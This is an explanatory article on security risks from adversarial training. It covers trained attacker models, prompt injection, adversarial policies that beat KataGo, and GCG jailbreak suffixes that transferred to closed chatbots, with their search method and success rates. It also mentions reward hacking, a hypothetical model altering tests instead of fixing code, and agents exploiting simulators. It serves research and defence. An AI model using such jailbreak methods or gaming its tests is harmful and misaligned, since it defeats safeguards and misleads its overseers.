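# Security risks when adversarial training produces attack strategies against AI systems

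## How adversarial training and self-play produce attackers

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it learns to resist them. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers, after researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, now use versions of the method to help models resist people who try to manipulate them through text.

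Adversarial training needs a steady supply of attacks. People can write them by hand through red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Because people write slowly, developers have turned to a second model, the attacker, to generate attacks. The model under attack, the defender, has to resist while still doing its ordinary task. When the defender's training ends, the attacker still exists as a file that its owner can keep, reuse or lose, and it may work on systems other than the one it trained against.

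### The minimax problem

Many such attackers are trained with reinforcement learning. The model acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make actions that earned more reward more likely. The model learns from these rewards rather than from correct answers. For a chess program, the reward may be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss; for an attacker, it may be 1 whenever a judge, usually another model, decides that the defender has broken its rules. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, even if the designers didn't want it. Earning a reward or test score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

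Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \operatorname{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Bigr]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input such as a picture, y for its correct label, 𝒟 for the data that x and y come from, and E for the average over those data. The attacker can add any change δ in the set 𝒮 to the input. The loss L increases as the model's answer gets worse.

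The inner step of the formula (the max) holds the model fixed and searches the allowed changes for the one that does the most damage. The outer step (the min) adjusts the model to make this worst-case damage, averaged over the data, small. Training alternates between the two steps. It finds the worst inputs for the current model, trains on them, and then searches again because the model's weak points have changed.

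The set 𝒮 is part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker could shift every pixel by a small fixed amount, wanted a wrong label, and in the hardest tests could see the network's internals. A weaker attacker has only black-box access, meaning they can query the system but not see its internals. If the worst-case loss is small, no allowed attack will fool the model. This guarantee applies only to attacks within 𝒮, and only if the inner step found the worst case, which a search by small steps is not guaranteed to do. To check, the team restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final loss was nearly the same every time. This is decent evidence that the search was good enough for images, though the team acknowledges that isolated worse points may exist.

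If the inner search misses the worst attacks, the outer step minimises the wrong loss, and the defender looks robust because it hasn't been tested against strong enough attacks. A developer who wants a good defender therefore has a reason to build the strongest attacker they can. The same paper notes that the inner maximisation is exactly the problem of attacking a given network.

For image classifiers, this search leaves little behind. Each run produces a pattern of pixel changes for one picture, and the search procedure is already public. With language models, the search tends to produce something more lasting.

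### From pixels to prompts

Attacks on language models often take one of two forms. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect if the attacker hides it in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas an indirect injection usually comes from a third party. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, points out that indirect injections often harm the user.

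David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden instructions to approve the application, and the model may follow them. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by making the software treat commands and data differently. A language model doesn't separate the two. It receives one stream of text, made up of short units called tokens, and predicts the next token regardless of who wrote the earlier ones. David C concludes that developers may never fully fix this weakness and warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

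That last point also makes the minimax formula hard to apply to text, because nobody has a clearly defined set 𝒮 of allowed changes comparable to a limit on how far each pixel may move. In practice, the allowed attacks are whatever the attacker can produce, so the threat model depends partly on the attacker's ability.

Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack works. These two rates can differ greatly. If an attack succeeds on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times in each scenario will succeed in about 65% of scenarios. Interpreting a success rate also requires knowing whether the attack was adaptive, meaning designed or adjusted for the particular defence. A low success rate for a fixed list of old prompts is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who observes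 it and adapts.

Vassilev and colleagues describe automated red-teaming as using an attacker model, a target and a judge. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge rates how harmful the answer is. That rating can serve as the reward for training the attacker. The method requires only query access to each model, and no human has to refine the prompts.

A trained model now generates the worst-case inputs. A search over pixels starts again for each picture, whereas a trained attacker applies what it has learned to each new request and can write new attacks on demand. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports work at Meta to train a defender that was both safer and more helpful. The paper describes the resulting attacker as a "general-purpose red-teaming agent" for probing arbitrary models. It presents this as a benefit,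 which it is for red-teamers, but it would also benefit anyone who stole the attacker's weights.

### Why the attacker should move too

In the simplest arrangement, a developer trains an attacker against a frozen defender, trains the defender on the attacker's successful prompts, and may repeat the cycle some weeks later. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that the attacker overfits to a defence that will soon be obsolete, while the defender is always one round behind. When they trained an attacker against a static defender, its prompts were varied at first but then converged on a few dominant patterns, a problem known as mode collapse. A frozen defender makes this more likely because an attack that keeps working keeps earning reward.

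In self-play, models improve by competing with each other or with copies of themselves, so the attacker no longer trains against a fixed target. Self-play produced the strongest game-playing programs of the 2010s, including in Go, where a trained opponent later found a way to beat superhuman programs. Each side's progress gives the other a new problem to solve, so both keep learning. Similar strength also matters, because an agent facing a hopeless opponent wins whatever it does and gets the same reward for good moves as for better ones. Developers have since applied self-play to attacks on language models, and OpenAI used it at large scale to train its attacker GPT-Red.

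Liu and colleagues measured 21.8% more diversity in attacks from self-play than in attacks from training against a static defender. Their measure compares prompts by meaning, so an attacker that fails in many different ways would also score as diverse. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), a theoretical study from DeepMind, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues had argued for counting only differences that change who wins, which is the stricter test and the one a security team would care about.

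### Going round in circles

Self-play has its own weakness, which this made-up table shows with two attacks and two defences. Each cell gives the attack success rate per attempt.

| | Defence D1 | Defence D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A1 | 10% | 60% |
| Attack A2 | 80% | 20% |

When the developer deploys D1, the attacker's best choice is A2, which succeeds 80% of the time. The developer trains against A2 and arrives at D2, which lowers A2's success rate to 20%. A1 is now the better attack, succeeding 60% of the time. Training against A1 leads back to D1 and lowers A1's success rate to 10%, but A2 is then the better attack again. Each of these four steps improved results against the latest opponent, yet both sides end where they began. A developer who stops at D1 releases a model that A2 defeats 80% of the time, although the last test before release, against A1, showed a success rate of only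 10%.

Balduzzi and colleagues trace the failure to a hidden assumption in self-play, that an agent which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier agents. This holds in a transitive game, where one number per agent determines who wins, but not in rock-paper-scissors. They prove that every game of the type they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, so self-play can improve agents on the transitive part while cycling on the other. Their theorem covers symmetric games, in which both players draw on the same pool of agents. Games between an attacker and a defender are not symmetric, but the table shows that the failure does not depend on symmetry.

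The developer can do better by choosing a defence at random for each request, D1 with probability q and D2 otherwise, than by responding only to the latest attack. A1 then succeeds with probability 0.1q + 0.6(1 − q), and A2 with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q). These probabilities are equal, at about 42%, when q = 4/11. Similarly, if the attacker uses A1 with probability 6/11 and A2 otherwise, the attack succeeds about 42% of the time against either defence. These two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The developer does better than with one defence alone, because an attacker can succeed 80% of the time against D1 and 60% against D2.

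A 42% failure rate is still very high, so equilibrium does not mean the system is safe. It is the lowest rate these two defences allow, and only a new defence that works against both attacks would reduce it. An attack also remains useful after the defender has learned to counter it. A2 looks weak while D2 is in use, but it would work four times in five on any other company's system that resembles D1.

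Training can approach the equilibrium without anyone solving equations. In fictitious play, each side chooses its best response to the opponent's past moves, weighted by how often each has occurred. In the table, the developer would pick D1 only when A1 makes up more than 6/11 of past attacks, and the attacker would pick A1 only when D1 makes up less than 4/11 of past defences. Each choice pushes the shares back towards those thresholds. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

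Experiments partly support this. In a repeated form of rock-paper-scissors, *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) found that agents trained only against the latest opponent cycled, while agents trained against the full history did not. Dropping the earlier half of the history was enough to let old agents exploit the newest one. However, the agents trained only against the latest opponent were competitive in direct matches with the others, so cycling may not lead to poor tournament results.

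The zero-sum model also fits real attackers and defenders imperfectly, because the defender must be useful as well as safe. Paulus and colleagues note that if the attacker's reward is simply the defender's loss, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a proper refusal of a harmful request. They instead reward the attacker for making the defender mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, or harmless requests for harmful ones. The skills an attacker learns therefore depend on how its reward is defined.

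### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of such an arms race is a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained teams of one to three agents to play in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Hiders earned 1 point at each time step when no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise; seekers earned the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither side scored. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but earned nothing for touching them.

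At first the seekers chased the hiders, who ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to push boxes together into shelters and lock them. After another 75 million, the seekers were moving ramps up to the shelters and jumping in. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. The researchers thought this would be the last new strategy.

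By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents apply force to themselves whether or not their feet were on the ground, so a seeker could move a box by gripping it while standing on top. The team called this box surfing. Quanta Magazine reported that the designers had predicted chasing, hiding and fort building, but not box surfing. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

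Packt Hub, a technology news site, listed several other tricks that had less to do with the opposing team. Hiders used the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the arena, hiders in rare cases picked up a box and ran away with it forever. In the published version, an agent loses 10 points for straying too far. OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find an unintended way to exploit the environment or the physics engine.

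The ramp-using seekers attacked their opponents by exploiting how the hiders played. The runaway hiders attacked the environment, which means they exploited a flaw in the rules, the simulator, the scoring or the surrounding systems. One way to tell these attacks apart is by what would have to change for them to fail. The ramps stopped working when the hiders got better, but even the best seeker couldn't have caught a hider who had left the arena for good, so a designer had to intervene.

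Some cases are hard to classify. Box surfing relied on a quirk of the simulator, but the hiders could counter it by locking everything, though small teams often lacked the time. In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues had the hiders guard food and expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not move, and walled them in with boxes. The seekers had no way to prevent this, so by the test above the fault lay in the rules, even though it looks like an attack on the opponent.

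For language models, the opponent is the defender, and the environment includes the judge that assigns rewards, the test, and the computers they run on. More training can teach a defender to resist a prompt, but it doesn't fix a judge that is easily fooled or a computer that is poorly isolated. Engineers have to notice those flaws and repair them.

### Three ways for an attack to carry over

When a developer trains an attacker to write prompt injections against its own assistant, an attack transfers if the same prompt also works on another company's assistant. Whoever uses the prompt needs only its text, not the attacker model or any knowledge of the new target. Vassilev and colleagues report that jailbreaks generated against one model may transfer to closed models elsewhere. Attacks usually weaken when they transfer. On handwritten digits, the image classifiers of Mądry and colleagues kept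 more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks made with full access to the network, and more than 95% against transferred or black-box attacks. On small colour photographs, the figures were 46% and 64%. The new target's owner can also train against a prompt once it is discovered.

An attacker model's skill generalises if it can write new prompts that succeed against a new assistant, even when all its old ones fail. Researchers test for this by running the attacker, with little or no further training, against a system absent from its training and counting the successes. Blocking known prompts is a poor defence against such an attacker because it can adapt. The hide-and-seek experiments give some reason not to assume that such skills transfer easily. The agents coped with slightly more boxes, ramps or hiders than they had trained with. When Baker and colleagues retrained them on five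 new tasks in the same simulated world, the agents did somewhat better on three than agents starting from scratch. But they were slightly slower than those agents to learn to build a shelter round a fixed object, even though they had done something similar millions of times. These were small networks trained on a single game, so the result is only weak evidence about language models, which start with much broader knowledge.

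A disposition to exploit can generalise without anyone aiming the model at a target. Suppose a developer asks the model that learned to write injections to repair a program, and it alters the test that checks the program instead of fixing the fault. The model's habit of looking for loopholes has spread to a task that didn't call for an attack. No prompt has transferred, and the model may be no better at attacking than before. To test for this, a researcher gives the model ordinary work that contains a loophole and compares it with a model that had no adversarial training, because models may cheat for other reasons. The hide-and-seek agents could only move about an arena, so they provide no evidence for or against this kind of generalisation.

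## The learned strategy that beat superhuman Go programs

Two related research projects tested the expectation that a program that has improved through millions of games of self-play would be hard to exploit. In both, researchers trained an attacker (the "adversary" in their papers) against a frozen defender (the "victim"), and the attacker won even though it played the game itself badly.

### Winning without standing up

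*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used two-player contests in a physics simulator. In one, You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins by stopping the runner. The others were a penalty shoot-out and sumo wrestling. Each robot follows a policy, a rule that gives its next action in any situation. The policy's inputs include the positions of the opponent's joints. The policies under attack came from earlier research, where they had trained for at least 680 million time steps against older versions of their opponents.

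The attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the defender's training. It had black-box access to the defender's actions and earned a reward only at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Because the defender never changed, the two-player game became an ordinary one-player learning problem:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

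The rule T determines the next state from the current state s and both players' actions. The defender's action a_ν comes from a fixed policy π_ν, so Gleave and colleagues could build it into a new rule, T_α, that depends only on the state and the attacker's action a_α. For the attacker, the defender is then part of the simulated world, like gravity, and learning to beat it requires no general skill at the contest.

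In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker won 47% of contests against the runner, while the attacker won 86% in the same role. The attacker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner fell over even though the attacker hadn't touched it.

To find out why, the team hid the attacker from the runner by replacing the attacker's joint positions with fixed values from a typical start. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but it won 99% of contests against the attacker. Since the attacker made the same moves whether or not the runner could see it, it had been winning through what the runner observed of its body. Strange behavior alone was not enough, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

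The method did not always work. In sumo, where a fallen wrestler loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of bouts, one defender fell over trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents. The attacker also did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joints, perhaps because it then controlled fewer of the defender's inputs.

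Retraining the runner against this attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The team then ran the attack again on the retrained runner and got a new attacker that won at least as often as the old one had before the retraining. The new attacker had to lie down where the runner would trip over it, so the retraining seemed to stop attackers from winning through confusion alone.

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) removed physical contact. A simulated robot had to move boxes to a cart while a simulated person tried to lower its score from across a road the person could not cross. In one episode, the person loitered near a corner and the robot froze.

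All these robots were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come from limited ability. Researchers could test that explanation in Go, where the best programs play far better than any person.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition counts as a visit, so more visits mean more looking ahead. Wang and colleagues estimate, by chaining together ratings from several programs, that KataGo is stronger than any human once it uses more than about 128 visits per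 move. The main tests used thousands of visits, so KataGo would still be superhuman in them even if the true threshold were several times higher.

The attacker could place stones or pass, like any player. During training and play, it also had what the paper calls gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but could not see the network's parameters. An ordinary opponent doesn't have this access, but anyone who downloads KataGo has at least as much.

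The attacker began as a small network with random parameters, so at first it played at random. Against full-strength KataGo it would have lost every game and learned little, so the team started it against an early, weak version. Once it was winning more than half its games, the team moved it on to a stronger version, and later to versions with more search. The team trained it only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves.

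A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and the first attacker learned to get KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. Playing without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games to this attacker, which was trained with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. A human might pass in a similar position, thinking the game was already won, and some people suspected that KataGo was using settings meant for human opponents. But Wang and colleagues had switched those settings off, and KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. The attack failed when KataGo used even a modest amount of search, and a few lines of code that restricted passing stopped it completely.

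The team then ran the same training against the patched program. This attacker found a different weakness, which works just as well on KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, which makes that much search impractical as an everyday defence.

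Training the attacker took about 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or about three weeks on a hundred of them. That is 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A version saved about halfway through, at 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

This attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and in public games on the Go server KGS it settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker. These results are evidence against some researchers' earlier argument that such rock-paper-scissors cycles largely disappear at high levels of skill, which would have made self-play safer for strong programs than for weak ones.

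### The mistake on the board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. Playing well therefore depends largely on judging which groups can survive.

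The attacker starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker builds a looser wall around the ring. This puts the ring in danger, because the attacker can fill its liberties from both sides. KataGo could still save the ring, for example by capturing part of the wall or connecting to a safe group elsewhere. But it plays other moves until no escape remains, and then loses the ring and the game.

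In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, and it still had a chance to save the ring until move 189. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move. In these games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested an explanation. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information from all along the group, passing it from point to point. In a ring, that information comes back to where it started, and the network may count it again. If a ring had three liberties left and the network counted each of them three times, the ring would look as safe as a group with nine.

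Wang and colleagues looked inside the network for signs of this. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other but the state of the game almost the same. Activity in a few parts of the network's 26th layer differed sharply between the two positions, and later training on ring positions changed the same parts. These results are consistent with a specific fault in how the network handles rings, but they don't confirm Wu's account, and the team notes that the fault may begin in an earlier layer.

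More search helps KataGo because searching far enough ahead will reach the capture. The attacker partly adapted. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with fairly little search, the capture came about 6 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. In wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the gap was about 8 moves. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in each of five losing positions from games at 1 million visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

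Such rings are rare in normal games, so KataGo had encountered few of them in self-play. Professionals and amateurs had studied with the program since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. The researchers did not know about it themselves until their attacker found it.

### Other programs and human players

The team also tested the attacker, unchanged, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), far below its 97% win rate against KataGo. One reason is that the attacker still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and those predictions were often wrong. Even these few wins are notable, because top professionals almost never beat these programs and a beginner-level player with no special trick would have lost every game.

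Human players did much better with the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of the attacker's games and played the strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the project. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's closed program, FineArt.

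The attacker model did poorly against other Go programs because it had fitted its moves to one opponent. Pelrine could tell which parts of its play mattered, the ring and the encirclement, and handle the rest of the game with his own skill. He had no access to the other programs' networks and did not need thousands of practice games. An unmodified attacker's low success rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger, because a skilled person may be able to exploit the weakness it revealed far more reliably against other systems.

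### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu added hand-picked ring positions from the attacker's games to KataGo's continuing self-play. About 0.08% of self-play games began from such positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo used 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against the updated networks, which had seemed to be fixed. After about 1,155 more GPU-days, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings. The repair had nevertheless increased the compute needed for an attack. By the team's rough extrapolation, getting back above a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits might take about 10,000 GPU-days.

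Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued and grown. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training, each producing an improved defender and a new attacker. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the trouble with large groups.

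New attackers beat all three defences, with these results:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, KataGo of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
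| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The number of visits varies between rows, so the table doesn't rank the defences, but it shows how much a result can depend on search. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring attack on the December 2023 network, for example, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536.

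In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, the attacker arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly gives up two of its own. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account from the research group FAR.AI, explains that KataGo then tries to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had looked lost. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. KataGo was still vulnerable to this attack after practicing against a quite different one.

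In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, because its training data still included their games, so training was not cycling through the same attacks and defenses. Training failed because each new attacker used a slightly different ring, with other stones inside it or a different size and position, and what the defender had learned did not transfer to the new variant. Human players find the variants about equally easy to handle. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer also describes the attacks on the nine-round defender and the transformer as the same ring attack, and doubts that the details of any one variant matter much.

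The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's computation and had no access to the defenders from the first eight rounds. Its win rate fell from 81% to 4% with more search, which suggests that the nine rounds gave some protection. It stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days of training, whereas the original attacker had improved quickly against the original KataGo at similar levels of search. The ninth-round attacker, which built on the training of all its predecessors, showed that stronger attacks existed, but it had used 26% as much computation as the defender.

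Convolution can't be the sole cause, because the vision transformer was vulnerable too. Tseng and colleagues trained this program only on its own games, and with 32,768 visits it reached the level of top human players, winning two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had trained only on KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without retraining. After retraining, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The vulnerable programs had still all trained through self-play, against opponents as strong as themselves and with the same blind spots. Tseng and colleagues consider this training method a likely cause, although they can't exclude a broader problem with neural networks, or that a much larger transformer would do better.

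They suggest that a defender might become robust if it could train against far more varied attacks. The obstacle is the computation needed to find attacks, which in the nine-round experiment was 18 times the computation needed to train the defender to resist them. More efficient search methods may help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations that make an agent fail without training an attacker. Other options are to train against a varied population of opponents, or to update the defender while an attack is under way.

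The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested, and it was still vulnerable. KataGo's development has continued, and later training may well have made ring attacks harder. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat at tasks such as winning a board game, uses KataGo version 1.18.2 as an opponent, but it doesn't measure KataGo's robustness, so it is no evidence that the weakness is gone. To show that the weakness is fixed, someone would have to try to train a new attacker against a current network and fail despite substantial effort, because KataGo has already passed tests against old attackers and then lost to new ones.

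### Is Go a fair test?

One objection is that the attacker trained under easier conditions than a real attacker might face. KataGo did not change during the training, which lasted about a million games, and the attacker could query KataGo's network without limit, including many times while planning each move. A company that sells access to a model could charge for such queries, limit them, or detect the pattern and close the account.

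This objection partly applies to an outsider who attacks a closed system from scratch, but it applies much less to someone who first develops the attack on an open system, as Pelrine's games show. Finding the ring strategy took an enormous number of queries, but using it on another program took none beyond the moves of the game. A developer who trains an attacker against its own model also avoids these limits, because it owns both.

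The frozen defender is fairly realistic. Developers usually release a model with fixed parameters, and Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers of safety-critical systems deliberately freeze a model after testing so that retraining does not introduce new faults. Wu also released improved KataGo networks for more than a year, and the researchers repeatedly trained attackers that beat them. But in every case the attacker could practise against a fixed copy for as long as it needed. A defender that changed every few hours would be a harder target, and none of these experiments tested one.

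In other ways Go favours the defender. KataGo is far better at Go than any human, its opponent has only a few hundred possible moves each turn, and it loses nothing by being cautious about rings. A chatbot's attacker can type almost anything, and the chatbot has to stay useful to honest users while it resists. If a superhuman program remains exploitable even with these advantages, high average skill is a weak reason to expect robustness elsewhere. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable for reasons specific to Go. The robot contests make this less likely, but those robots had also learned through self-play.

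The evidence about transfer is narrower. The Go programs that lost to ring attacks probably all learned in much the same way, from self-play combined with search, so their shared weakness is not very surprising. The Go results provide little evidence about how well a learned attack transfers between systems with different designs and training data.

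## Attack suffixes that carried over from open to closed language models

Language models offer a better test of transfer than Go programs, because rival companies build them with different data, designs and safety training. In the best-known result, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), researchers used small open models to search for short strings of text that would make the models comply with harmful requests. When they added the same strings to requests sent to closed chatbots, several also complied.

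These strings, known as adversarial suffixes, look mostly like gibberish. They came from a search much like the one for pixel changes in images, not from a trained attacker.

### Searching for compliance

People wrote most earlier jailbreaks by hand, and automatic searches had worked poorly against chat models. One difficulty is that text is made of separate tokens, so a search can't change a word by a small amount to see whether that helps, as it can with the brightness of a pixel.

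The search also needs a number to improve. Zou and colleagues chose the probability that the model's answer would open by agreeing to the request. For a request x and a suffix s, the search tries to minimise this loss:

$$L(s) = -\log p(y^{*}\mid x, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p\bigl(y^{*}_{i}\mid x, s, y^{*}_{1},\dots,y^{*}_{i-1}\bigr)$$

Here y* is an opening of H tokens that agrees to the request and restates it. A model predicts each token from the ones before, so once it has begun to comply it usually continues, and the search doesn't need to target the rest of the answer. Without the restatement, a suffix could succeed by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke, because the model would also answer that with "sure".

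The method, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradient, which estimates how a small change in each input would affect the loss. It uses these estimates to shortlist tokens that might lower the loss at each position in the suffix. The estimates are rough, so the search picks 512 replacements at random from the shortlists, measures the true loss for each and keeps the best. It repeats this 500 times. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, so the team searched on open models.

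A suffix tuned to one request on one model may depend on quirks of both. The team therefore summed the losses over 25 requests, adding each request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also summed the losses over two versions of Vicuna, an open chat model, and in one run included two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. A suffix can lower the total only by exploiting something these requests and models have in common, which an unseen model is more likely to share than one model's quirks.

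The search can still overfit. During the four-model run, success against closed models rose for the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models did not get worse. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transfer, describes a similar pattern across requests. Suffixes that ended the search with a high loss worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for low-loss suffixes.

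### Results on closed models

Zou and colleagues tried the suffixes on 388 harmful requests that they had not used in the search. The table shows the share of requests that each closed model complied with.

| Closed model | No suffix | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
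| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any suffix worked, which is the right measure for an attacker who can try again. The Vicuna column gives the better of two suffixes. For Google's PaLM-2, the team drew eight answers per attempt and counted a success if any complied, so its rates look higher than they would under the rule used for the other models.

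Claude 2 almost always refused. The team suspected that a content filter on Anthropic's models had blocked some attempts. Adding Guanaco to the models used in the suffix search raised the attack success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4.

As in Go, a person could improve on the attacks the search had found. One researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

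Before publishing, the team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and expected the specific examples in the paper to stop working. They released the full method, arguing that any dedicated team would eventually have found it.

### Why a suffix might work on another model

Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were easy to attack because Vicuna's developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Among image classifiers, attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models.

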